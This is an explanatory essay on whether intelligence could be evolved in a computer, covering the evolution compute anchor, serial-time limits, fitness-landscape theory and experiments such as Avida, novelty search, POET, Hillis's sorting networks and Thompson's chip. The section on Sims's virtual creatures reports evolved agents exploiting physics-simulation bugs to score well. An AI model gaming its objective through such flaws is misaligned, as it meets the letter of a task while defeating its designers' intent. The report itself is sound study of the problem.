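A programmer need not repeat everything that evolution did. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and a larger brain can reduce both by using more energy and taking longer to mature. In very dangerous places, animals die before they can benefit from what they learn. Much selection acts on immune systems and the parasites they fight, and selection also has to keep removing the same lethal mutations as they recur. A programmer could reward intelligence directly and set gradually harder tests.

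Shulman and Bostrom expect these savings to be large but have no way of measuring them, and say they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Some of the apparent waste may also have been useful. For example, competition with other animals could be part of the reason intelligence was an advantage.

The estimates also leave out the animals' environment. Neurons fire in response to what an animal sees and touches, so a simulation has to compute that too. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the objections to the evolution anchor and found that simulating the environment could take anywhere from a negligible amount of computation to far more than simulating the brains. Running a world like the video game Minecraft's for 10^16 seconds would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP to the original 10^41, while simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take around 10^60 FLOP. Another critic, Jennifer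 Lin, adds that the simulation would need bodies to connect brains to their surroundings, and a set of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution explored.

A simulated environment with a level of detail between a video game and a molecular model of the Earth seems reasonable. If the brains take 10^25 floating-point operations per second (FLOPS) of simulated time, using the same amount again for the environment would provide 2 × 10^12 FLOPS for every patch of the Earth's surface ten metres square. That is roughly what a good graphics card can do, and it would probably be enough for decent scenery and simple physics. But if the environment's total is divided among 10^21 worms, each gets only 10,000 FLOPS, which would not be enough to simulate mud and chemistry in much detail, if those details matter.

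Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving intelligence in a computer would require a copy of nature. They think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better. They also consider using robots, whose physics wouldn't have to be simulated. But robots would have to live in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

Some estimates start from sunlight instead of the computation needed to simulate evolution. Ege Erdil converted the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the theoretical limit of efficiency and got 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of the human body instead and propose an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP. That seems too low to be a safe bound. At the brain's efficiency of about 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 10^16 seconds would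 power about 10^47 FLOP, so their figure must count only a small part of that sunlight. Energy use is also a poor guide to how much computation a simulation needs, because a computer has to perform calculations to simulate even processes that involve none, such as a rock falling.

The computation needed also depends on how lucky evolution was on Earth. If only one planet in a million like the Earth produces intelligence, an experimenter should expect to need a million runs, which raises the total from 10^41 FLOP to 10^47. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction of up to this size among the criticisms.

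### The gap to present machines

Grok 4, a language model xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to outside estimates. Later training runs have probably been larger, so 10^27 is a reasonable round figure for the largest. The evolution anchor is 10^14 times that. If the 10^27 figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the dates below move by less than two years at recent growth rates.

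How long it would take to close the gap depends on how far the required computation can be reduced and on whether spending grows as well as hardware performance. The computing used in the largest training runs has recently grown by a factor of four or five a year, mostly because companies have spent more. Shulman and Bostrom report a tenfold increase every 6.7 years for ordinary computers, which is closer to what better hardware provides on a fixed budget.

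| Savings over natural evolution | FLOP still needed | Years if computing grows fourfold a year | Years at tenfold every 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 23 | 94 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 15 | 60 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 7 | 27 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | 0 | 0 |

The 23-year figure is not realistic. Over that time, hardware improving tenfold every 6.7 years would provide 3.5 of the 14 orders of magnitude, and increased spending would have to provide the other 10.5. Even if a large training run now costs only $100 million, the final one would cost about $3 × 10^18, tens of thousands of times what the world economy produces in a year. If savings reduced the required computation by 10 orders of magnitude, the final run would take place in seven years and cost about $100 billion, which is enormous but possible.

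The last row is too good to be true for a different reason. A single V100, a chip from 2017, can perform up to 10^14 FLOPS, so it would finish 10^16 FLOP in under two minutes. If anyone knew how to cut 25 orders of magnitude from the evolution anchor, hobbyists could already evolve a mind. A reduction that large makes more sense when applied to the top of the neuron table, where it would bring 4 × 10^51 FLOP down to about the size of a large training run today.

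*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a 2025 review found Cotra's forecast had underestimated the yearly growth in "effective" computing, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. But those improvements mostly reduce the computation needed to train one large network by gradient descent, which calculates how each connection should change, and would not necessarily do the same for evolving brains by mutation and selection.

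Cotra never expected AI to need as much computing as evolution did, and gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent. The anchor based on one human lifetime is only 10^24 FLOP, the computation of a brain running at 10^15 FLOPS for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Another anchor, of about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, assumes that engineers could search over something as compact as the genome, much as Zador describes evolution doing. Cotra doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact code. Still, one lifetime takes 17 orders of magnitude less computation than the whole of evolution, so a project that started with a good learner could need far less computing, if people can build one without evolving it.

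### What more processors cannot shorten

All these figures measure the amount of work, without accounting for the limit on how much a larger machine can speed up evolution. Suppose a population has a million candidates, each takes one second to score, and the search needs 100,000 generations. One processor would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,170 years. A million processors, with one candidate each, would take 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours. A second million would sit idle, because the generations have to run one after another.

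Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes the general limit:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Here $S$ is how many times faster the job runs on $N$ processors than on one, and $p$ is the share of the work that can be divided among the processors. As $N$ grows, $p/N$ shrinks towards zero, but the remaining share, $1-p$, stays the same. Suppose that comparing scores and choosing parents takes 0.1 percent of the work and must be done on one processor. The speed-up can then never exceed 1,000, and the search takes more than three years on a million processors instead of 28 hours. Island and cellular models, in which candidates mate locally, help by dividing up this work too, but generations must still run one after another.

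Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would require completing each simulated second in a billionth of a second. In that time, a present-day processor completes only a few cycles and light travels 30 centimetres. A simulated neuron typically advances in steps of a millisecond or less, so the machine would have to complete at least a thousand steps in that billionth of a second. No number of processors would make this possible, because each step depends on the last. Even at 1,000 times natural speed, simulating a billion years would take a million years.

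The experimenter therefore has to simulate shorter lives and fewer generations than evolution had on Earth. If animals had bred once a year for a billion years and a one-second test could replace each lifetime, running the generations one after another would take 32 years on a computer of any size. One second may also be too short to test the kind of learner Clune wants to evolve, which has to show that it can improve with practice.

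Parallel computers can overcome bad luck in evolution much better than the Earth could. If a simulated world has one chance in a thousand of passing a hard step in evolution, an experimenter can run a thousand copies at once and expect about one success. With five such steps, the chance that a single world passes them all is one in 10^15. But a computer, unlike the Earth, can save the state of a successful world and copy it before the next step. Each step then needs about a thousand tries, or 5,000 in total, instead of 10^15 complete histories.

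The trick works only if the experimenter can recognise which world has passed the step. Mitchell's idealized genetic algorithm had a similar weakness, since it required advance knowledge of which blocks to save. Shulman suggests that one of the Earth's hard steps may have been an early nervous system that happened to scale well, which no observer at the time would have noticed. An experimenter who copied only the worlds with the most intelligent worms could easily have discarded it.

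## Why evolutionary search gets stuck and what helps it

An evolutionary search can fail by discarding a worm whose nervous system would later have scaled well. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the best candidate worse, although some larger change would make it much better. How long the search stays stuck depends mainly on how many small changes have to happen together to improve the candidate.

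### Crossing a gap

The delay is easy to calculate for the Jump problem, which crossover handles well. With strings of 100 bits and a gap of 5, the score rises with the number of ones up to 95, drops for strings with 96 to 99, and is highest for the string of 100 ones. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one string, flips each bit with probability 1/100, and accepts the new string unless it scores worse. It soon reaches 95 ones. To improve further, it must flip all five remaining zeros in one step without flipping any of the 95 ones.

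Each bit flips independently of the others, so for strings of length $n$ and a gap of $k$, the chance of this is the product of two factors:

$$P_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-k}$$

The first factor is the chance that the $k$ zeros all flip, and the second is the chance that none of the ones do. The expected wait is $1/P_k$ evaluations. If each evaluation takes one second, the waits are:

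| Gap | Expected evaluations | Time on one processor | Time on a million processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 2.6 × 10^10 | 820 years | 7 hours |
| 8 bits | 2.5 × 10^16 | 800 million years | 800 years |
| 10 bits | 2.5 × 10^20 | 7.8 trillion years | 7.8 million years |

Each extra bit in the gap multiplies the wait by 99, so a million processors make up for only three more bits. They are enough to solve the problem with a gap of 5 but too few for a gap of 10. Larger populations don't reduce the total work either. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that standard algorithms without crossover need on the order of n^k evaluations, whatever their population size.

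Raising the probability that each bit flips from 1/100 to 10/100 would cut the wait at a gap of 10 to about 1.3 × 10^14 evaluations, or four years on the million processors. But choosing this rate requires knowing the width of the gap, and so much mutation would slow the earlier climb. Heavy-tailed mutation avoids the need to choose a single rate by picking a new one at random each time, usually low but occasionally high. For a gap of fixed width k, the wait still grows as n^k.

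*The Runtime of the Compact Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2019) describes a hybrid method with a form of crossover that sets each bit by majority vote among the parents. If few parents have a zero in any given position, the result is all ones. The running time then grows only in proportion to n, as long as the gap is no wider than about the logarithm of n. The method suits this problem unusually well, since there are few problems where a majority vote among mediocre candidates produces the best one.

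Jump also has no way round its gap, but a real problem might. Suppose the string abc scores 2. Changing either a to A or b to B lowers the score to 1, but changing both raises it to 6, so the direct route has a gap of two. The search can still reach ABc without its score ever falling if changing c to C first gives 3, then changing a to A gives 4, changing b to B gives 5, and changing C back to c gives 6. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) illustrates this kind of detour, through a mutation that is later undone.

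Two mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis when the presence of each determines whether the other is helpful or harmful. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reports that a landscape without neutral mutations can't have more than one peak unless it contains such a pair. But with many genes, a landscape can have a single peak even if almost every pair of mutations shows reciprocal sign epistasis. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the number of peaks is a poor guide to whether a population can reach a high one. Nobody has measured how wide the gaps on the way to intelligence are, or how many detours there are around them.

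### Climbs that take too long

An evolutionary search can also fail without getting stuck. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes a less familiar failure, in which every step is an improvement but the search takes exponentially long to reach any peak.

A three-bit example shows how a climb can pass through every possible string. The eight strings score 0 to 7 in this order: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each differs from the next by one bit, so a search that starts at 000 and always takes the smallest available improvement visits all eight. Adding a fourth bit can double the climb. The search follows the same path with the new bit at 0, flips that bit to 1, and then goes back along the path. With 100 bits, the climb passes through about 10^30 strings. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*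 (2026) traces this construction to Klee and Minty in the 1970s and lists many later versions.

Here the climber could have avoided the long route, because one flip leads straight from 000 to 100. Kaznatcheev found landscapes where long routes are harder to avoid. In the NK model, each of N genes adds an amount to the score that depends on its own state and the states of K others. Even with K as low as 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every upward path is exponentially long. Other landscapes have a single peak and a short path to it from everywhere, but a climber that picks improvements at random will probably miss the short path. Its expected number of steps grows roughly as e raised to the cube root of the number of genes. Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and 10^43 for a million.

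Most computer scientists assume that some problems of finding a local peak have no fast algorithm. Kaznatcheev's most general result is that, if they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape with K = 2, even if it uses recombination or random drift.

These are worst cases, and real fitness landscapes may be much easier. Kaznatcheev studied worst cases because so little was known about real landscapes. At the time, the largest set of measurements covered 418 of the 512 variants of a landscape with nine positions.

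The results also concern reaching a peak, which evolution does not have to do. Even on an exponentially long climb, every step makes the organism fitter. In a 2019 paper in *Genetics*, summarised in the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, Kaznatcheev argues that hard landscapes could let fitness grow almost without limit while selection slowly weakens. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) also connects such landscapes with open-ended evolution, because a population that can't settle on a peak has to keep changing. The mathematics that rules out a quick optimum can therefore help the case for evolution, but it doesn't show whether the improvements include intelligence.

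### What a score leaves out

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm feasible if its running time is polynomial in the problem size, n. If the time grows as n³, for example, doubling n multiplies the time by eight. If it grows as 2^n, doubling n from 50 to 100 multiplies the time by 2^50, or about 10^15.

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which abilities evolution can produce within polynomial limits. He models an organism as a rule that chooses a response to each set of conditions, and its fitness as how well its responses agree with the ideal ones. Selection depends only on this overall fitness. In each generation, it can test a polynomial number of mutants on a polynomial number of conditions. An ability is evolvable if selection can always get close to the ideal rule in a polynomial number of generations.

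When every combination of conditions is equally common, rules such as "respond if all the conditions on this list hold" are evolvable, but parity rules, which say to respond if an odd number of the conditions on a list hold, are not. Thirty conditions allow about a billion lists, and an organism whose list is wrong by one or more items is right exactly half the time. A nearly correct list therefore scores no better than a mostly wrong one, so selection cannot favor lists that are closer to the correct one.

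But parity is easy to learn from examples. Someone who sees the ideal response in about forty cases can almost always work out the list by solving simple equations. The proof therefore depends on evolution receiving only a total score, which is the limitation Turing saw in teaching by reward and punishment. An animal that learns can observe individual cases, so evolution could get around the limit by producing an animal that can learn the rule instead of producing the rule itself.

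Some theories explain how people think quickly by supposing that evolution equipped them with suitable shortcuts. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that no algorithm can reliably find the right shortcuts in polynomial time, so these theories only move the computational difficulty from the mind to evolution. Evolving a general-purpose problem solver is tractable in the same model, but the mind then faces the difficulty, and the paper leaves open how the mind handles it.

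### How long a new function takes to find

How long evolution takes also depends on where it starts. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) estimated how long a population takes to discover a new biological function in a genetic sequence with a four-letter alphabet. They assumed that the function works in any sequence close enough to some ideal one, and that all other sequences are equally fit.

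A random sequence matches the ideal one at about a quarter of its positions. Even if the target includes every sequence that matches at half of them, random mutation tends to lead away from it. A sequence of 1,000 letters that matches at 500 positions moves further from the ideal if a mutation hits any of those 500. It moves closer only if a mutation hits one of the other 500 and picks the right letter out of three. A mutation is therefore three times as likely to move the sequence away as to move it closer.

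Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the expected time to reach the target region is exponential in the length of the sequence whenever the region requires clearly more matches than a random sequence would have. In the example, only about one random sequence in 10^64 is in the target region. Bacteria dividing every twenty minutes for 3.5 billion years would produce about 10^14 generations. Even 10^30 bacteria, each trying a new sequence every generation, would test only about 10^44 sequences in that time. The expected time remains exponential even with a polynomial number of independent searches.

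A process that keeps producing good starting points does help. When a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep working while the other mutates. If a useful new function is two letters away in a sequence of 1,000, the next two mutations to a spare copy have about one chance in 4.5 million of being the right ones. Most copies will mutate away from the target and fail, but duplication keeps supplying new ones. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a regeneration process and prove that it reduces the search time to polynomial. The search needs both nearby starting points and a continuing supply of them, because a single attempt is unlikely to succeed even from close to the target.

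The exponential result depends heavily on the assumption that fitness is flat outside the target. It also assumes that evolution has to find a particular function, whereas organisms can use whatever helps them. Chatterjee and colleagues grant that some functions may be common enough to turn up in random sequences. Their results favour designs for evolved intelligence in which earlier abilities bring later ones within reach over designs that offer no reward until the difficult ability appears.

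### The Avida experiment

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this directly in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used a system called Avida, in which digital organisms, which are short programs, copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions handled copying and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors replaced, added or deleted instructions.

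An organism could earn more processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers. The only logic operation among its 26 instructions was "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. A program can build every other function by combining nands. The hardest of the nine, EQU, gives 1 wherever two numbers have the same bit and takes at least five nands. The shortest program the experimenters could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing one of the easiest functions doubled an organism's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

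They ran this for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations under different reward schemes:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs on average, about 21 million compared with 12 million. The middle row covers every way of removing one or two of the eight simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. So evolution needed some of the simpler functions, but no particular one was essential. The difference between 46 and 34 percent could be due to chance.

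Lenski and colleagues traced one population that evolved the logic function EQU back to its ancestor. EQU appeared after 111 steps, counting only generations in which the offspring differed from its parent; 45 steps were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU destroyed the simpler NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had this damaged program, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. When the experimenters reversed the harmful mutation, EQU stopped working. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation just before it appeared. A search that kept only improvements would have missed those routes.

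Lenski and colleagues chose functions that build on one another and set the rewards to rise with difficulty, so they expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck". They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate forms, and that their experiment confirmed this by showing what happens without them.

That is a good answer for biology, where the claim being tested is that complex features can evolve through simpler ones that are already useful. It helps less with evolving intelligence, because researchers would have to reward the simpler abilities that lead to it, and nobody has a list of them. The experiment shows that the list can be incomplete, but not how incomplete, because it included no reward schemes with one to five simpler functions.

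The experimenters also set EQU as a task in advance, so at most the ways the populations performed it count as unforeseen. The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014) points out that the 23 populations performed EQU in 23 different ways, none of which matched the 19-instruction program written by hand.

### Novelty search

An experimenter who doesn't know the stepping stones could try rewarding anything new. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that rewarding progress towards the goal, the usual approach, can be worse than giving no reward. Their example is a woven finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push their fingers further in. A fitness function that measured how far out the fingers were would be deceptive, because it would reward pulling.

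Novelty search keeps the population, mutation and crossover of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm but replaces the fitness score. The program records what each candidate does and compares this with the rest of the population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were new at the time. The novelty score is the average distance to the nearest ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

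Here $x$ is the new behaviour, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours on record, and "dist" is the experimenter's measure of how different two behaviours are. If $k$ is 2, a behaviour with neighbours at distances of 1 and 1 scores 1, and one with neighbours at distances of 6 and 8 scores 7. The second gets more offspring even if it is further from the goal.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had a small neural network, and evolution could change its connections and size. The fitness-based search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line, and the novelty search rewarded them for finishing where few others had. A third search selected parents at random. In the hard maze, dead ends came close to the goal and the correct route first led away from it.

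| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by fitness-based search | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40, but three times as slowly | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the hard maze, the fitness function did no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage in the paper gives fitness-based search four successes instead of three, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

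The last row shows the weakness of novelty search. With two walls missing, robots could wander into empty space, where every new place counted as novel but didn't help them learn to solve mazes. The enclosed maze had limited the possible behaviours to useful ones. Novelty search also depends on how the experimenter describes behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only a robot's distance from the goal rather than its position, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39, because robots at opposite ends of the maze could have the same recorded distance.

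The designers therefore still have to know which differences matter, though they don't have to list the stepping stones. For a maze, the final position is an obvious thing to compare, but it is unclear how to measure the difference between two ways of thinking.

The ability to learn may be a deceptive goal. Risi, Stanley and colleagues (2009), in *How novelty search escapes the deceptive trap of learning to learn*, explain that when learning at first makes little difference to fitness, evolution can raise scores more easily by improving fixed behaviour. A population can become very good at this and never develop learning. This is a problem for Clune's plan to evolve general learners, and one reason for it to change the tasks constantly.

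### Keeping many kinds of candidate

Novelty search ignores quality, which is wasteful when quality could help guide the search. Quality-diversity methods look for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

The experimenter chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features. The program picks a filled cell at random, mutates its candidate, and measures the result's features and score. If the matching cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score, the new candidate goes there. A tall, heavy robot never competes with a short, light one, so a mediocre kind of robot can survive long enough to lead to something better.

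In tests on neural networks and soft-bodied robots, Mouret and Clune found that MAP-Elites explored more of the possibilities than other methods, and its best solution also tended to be better. A related experiment the same year gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 ways to walk, evolved in simulation and sorted by how much each leg touched the ground. When the experimenters damaged the robot's legs, it took less than two minutes to use the map to find a gait that still worked. The map offered alternatives because the search had kept gaits that weren't the best overall.

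However, the grid limits how many features the method can use. With ten divisions per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. So the experimenter has to choose a few features that matter, as in novelty search.

Island models preserve variety without anyone choosing features, by keeping separate populations that occasionally exchange members. In 2010 Jörg Lässig and Dirk Sudholt proved that an island model can solve a problem designed for the purpose in polynomial time, while a single population needs exponential time. Each candidate solution is a string of blocks, and each block offers two routes that look equally good at first, although one is a dead end. A single population soon settles on one route in each block, so its chance of getting 40 blocks right is about one in a trillion (1 in 2^40).

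Suppose there are 20 islands. The chance that all of them take the wrong route in the same block is about one in a million. Once the correct route starts to score higher, migrants from the islands that found it can take over the others, and they all start the next block from a good position. Copying a successful simulated world before its next hard step works the same way. Without migration, the islands are just 20 separate attempts at the whole string, a kind of parallel search that Chatterjee and colleagues found to be of little use. Isolated populations of programs also failed at hard tasks in a 2026 experiment. With too much migration, the islands behave like one large population. Variety needs similar protection when a language model writes the mutations, because its suggestions tend to resemble one another.

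### Environments that evolve with their solvers

All these methods keep the task fixed. If the task changes along with the candidates, each task can prepare them for a harder one. The older way to do this is to let candidates compete, so that each improvement makes the task harder for the others. Lehman and Stanley list the common failures: competitors settle for mediocre play, cycle through the same strategies, or become so unequal that neither learns from the contest.

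POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, evolves obstacle courses instead of opponents. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published it in 2019. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground and then repeats three steps:

1. It mutates existing courses by changing the roughness of the ground, the width of the gaps, or the height of the stumps and steps. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefers those that differ most from earlier ones.
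2. It improves each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

The transfers can help a walker escape a local optimum. In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling along on one knee, since nothing there required it to stand. Its copy on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up to get over them. When POET moved this upright walker back to the flat course, it soon outperformed the original.

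The experimenters then took hard courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers on them from scratch, using the same optimisation method. These walkers failed, and on three of the courses none scored above 40, where 230 counted as success. A typical failure was to stop in front of an obstacle, because falling lowered the score and standing still did not. Stopping was a local optimum, much like the dead ends in the maze.

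A stronger control trained the walkers on a curriculum that began with flat ground and gradually approached the target course, using as much computing as POET. These walkers solved some of the easier targets but not the hardest ones. POET without transfers did not solve the hardest class of courses either. So gradually increasing the difficulty was not enough, and the useful stepping stones included courses that did not look like steps towards the target.

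The comparison favours POET in one respect, because it used courses that POET had already generated and solved. It shows that direct training can't reproduce POET's successes, but not that POET could solve a hard course somebody else had chosen, since POET has no way to target a particular course. Its designers also fixed the walker's body and the kinds of obstacle in advance, so its walkers could get better at crossing rough ground but never met a problem that required anything else.

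## What evolved systems have done that their designers did not expect

Nearly thirty years before POET, Hillis used the Connection Machine to evolve tests along with the candidate programs. The work produced one of the best-documented cases of evolved programs that their author could not explain.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

*Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) describes a search for sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, a network can compare the first two positions, then the last two, then the first two again. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, and the last comparison changes nothing. Engineers can build a sorting network directly into a circuit, so saving even one comparison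 is useful.

Experts had been wrong before about how few comparisons a network needs to sort 16 numbers. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a method that needed 65 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others got down to 63 in 1964. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis began.

Hillis evolved a population of 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, where each network mated with a near neighbour. A network's score was the share of test lists it sorted correctly, and the worse half of each generation left no offspring. In runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network used 65 comparisons, no better than the best known in 1962. The population kept getting stuck at local optima. A related paper, *Punctuated Equilibrium Due to Epistasis*, attributes the stop-and-start progress of such runs to interactions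 between genes. Most of the tests had also become so easy that they could not separate a good network from a slightly better one.

Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. When a flawed design spread, lists that exposed the flaw spread after it, so the design could not dominate for long. These runs did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

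Two details of the set-up make this result less impressive. Hillis started every network with the 32 comparisons that begin most of the best human designs, so evolution probably supplied only about 29 of the 61. The encoding also allowed no network with fewer than 60 comparisons, so the search could at best have equalled Green's record. In 1995, however, Hugues Juillé evolved a network for 13 numbers with 45 comparisons, one fewer than the best human design.

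Hillis also evolved ordinary sorting programs from random instructions. In *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves* (Hillis, 1996), he calls one of them much more efficient than anything he could have written by hand, and says he can't explain how it works. He repeated this twenty years later in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, saying that he could see every line of the code but could not explain why those instructions sorted numbers.

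People can trust a sorting network without understanding how it works, because they can test it completely. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so a network for 16 numbers needs only 2^16, or 65,536, tests. Hillis also argues that people could trust an evolved program to fly an aeroplane, because they already trust human pilots, whose brains nobody understands either. This argument is weaker because nobody can list every situation an aeroplane might meet, and a pilot has general abilities to fall back on when something new happens.

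Hillis asked for programs that sort, and the ones he got do so in a way that nobody anticipated. An unforeseen form of intelligence requires this, but it also requires generality, and these programs are not at all general.

### Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994, Karl Sims, who worked at Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, evolved the bodies and brains of virtual creatures together. The creatures were made of rectangular blocks connected by joints, and they lived in simulated water or on simulated land. Their genes were growth instructions that could use the same part several times, so one description of a flipper could produce four flippers, each with its own copy of the circuit that moved it. Baum and Zador find this kind of compact rule in real genomes.

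Sims typically kept 300 creatures, bred each new generation from the best fifth, and ran the search for 50 to 100 generations. This took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. The swimmers included paddlers, tail-waggers and long water snakes. On land, some creatures crawled like inchworms or hopped, and some rocked forward by waving a limb in the air. When Sims rewarded creatures for following a light, some swimmers evolved steering fins. In a companion paper, *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), the creatures competed against one another.

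*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes problems with Sims's first attempts. Sims scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and the population evolved into tall, stiff towers that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to get a little further. So Sims had to let every body settle on the ground before the timing began. Some swimmers gained free energy by twitching small body parts so fast that errors built up in the physics calculations. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* offers a video that includes some of these failures.

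The legitimate gaits were also unforeseen solutions, since Sims selected for movement and the bodies that achieved it were unexpected. He also put a water snake on land, where its descendants evolved to crawl. This took a new round of evolution because the snake itself had not learned anything it could use on land.

Later researchers reproduced Sims's results on standard PCs, without a parallel supercomputer, and in some cases extended them. Taylor and Massey review several of these projects in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*.

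### A circuit that depended on one chip

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a physical chip instead of in a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, first reported in 1996. The chip's cells can take on different functions and connections, and a string of 1,800 bits set up 100 of them. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

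This would be easy for a circuit with a clock, which could time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while the waves last around 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The genetic algorithm began with 50 random strings. For each string, a computer configured the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. At five seconds per string, 5,000 generations take about two weeks, and Thompson worked on something else during the run.

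None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was usually high for one tone and low for the other, though the waveforms looked strange. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

A logic gate is a small group of transistors, which designers keep either fully on or fully off, but the finished circuit also used the states in between. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Some cells mattered even though no wire led from them to the output. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

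The circuit did not transfer well. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip. This is to be expected, because every circuit was tested on the same chip in the same room, so selection gave no advantage to designs that would work elsewhere.

Lehman and colleagues also point out that Thompson had hoped for a circuit that could tell the tones apart. Only how the circuit did this was a surprise, which makes it another unforeseen solution, although an extreme one. The experiment also needed some careful design. In earlier experiments, Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and these failed. He also had to calibrate the final score, because otherwise the search got stuck on a plain connection from input to output, which was a local optimum.

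### An antenna that flew

The best-known evolved object used outside the laboratory is an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three small satellites. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and their colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center encoded each antenna as a list of instructions for shaping wire, such as extending it a certain distance or turning it by a certain angle. A simulator calculated how well each antenna would send and receive at the required frequencies and angles.

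The winning design was a few centimetres high and looked like a badly bent paper clip. In the group's comparison, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a pair of conventional helical antennas a contractor had designed for the mission. When NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, the old antenna no longer met the requirements, so the group changed the fitness function and had a new design within about a month. The satellites carried it into orbit in March 2006.

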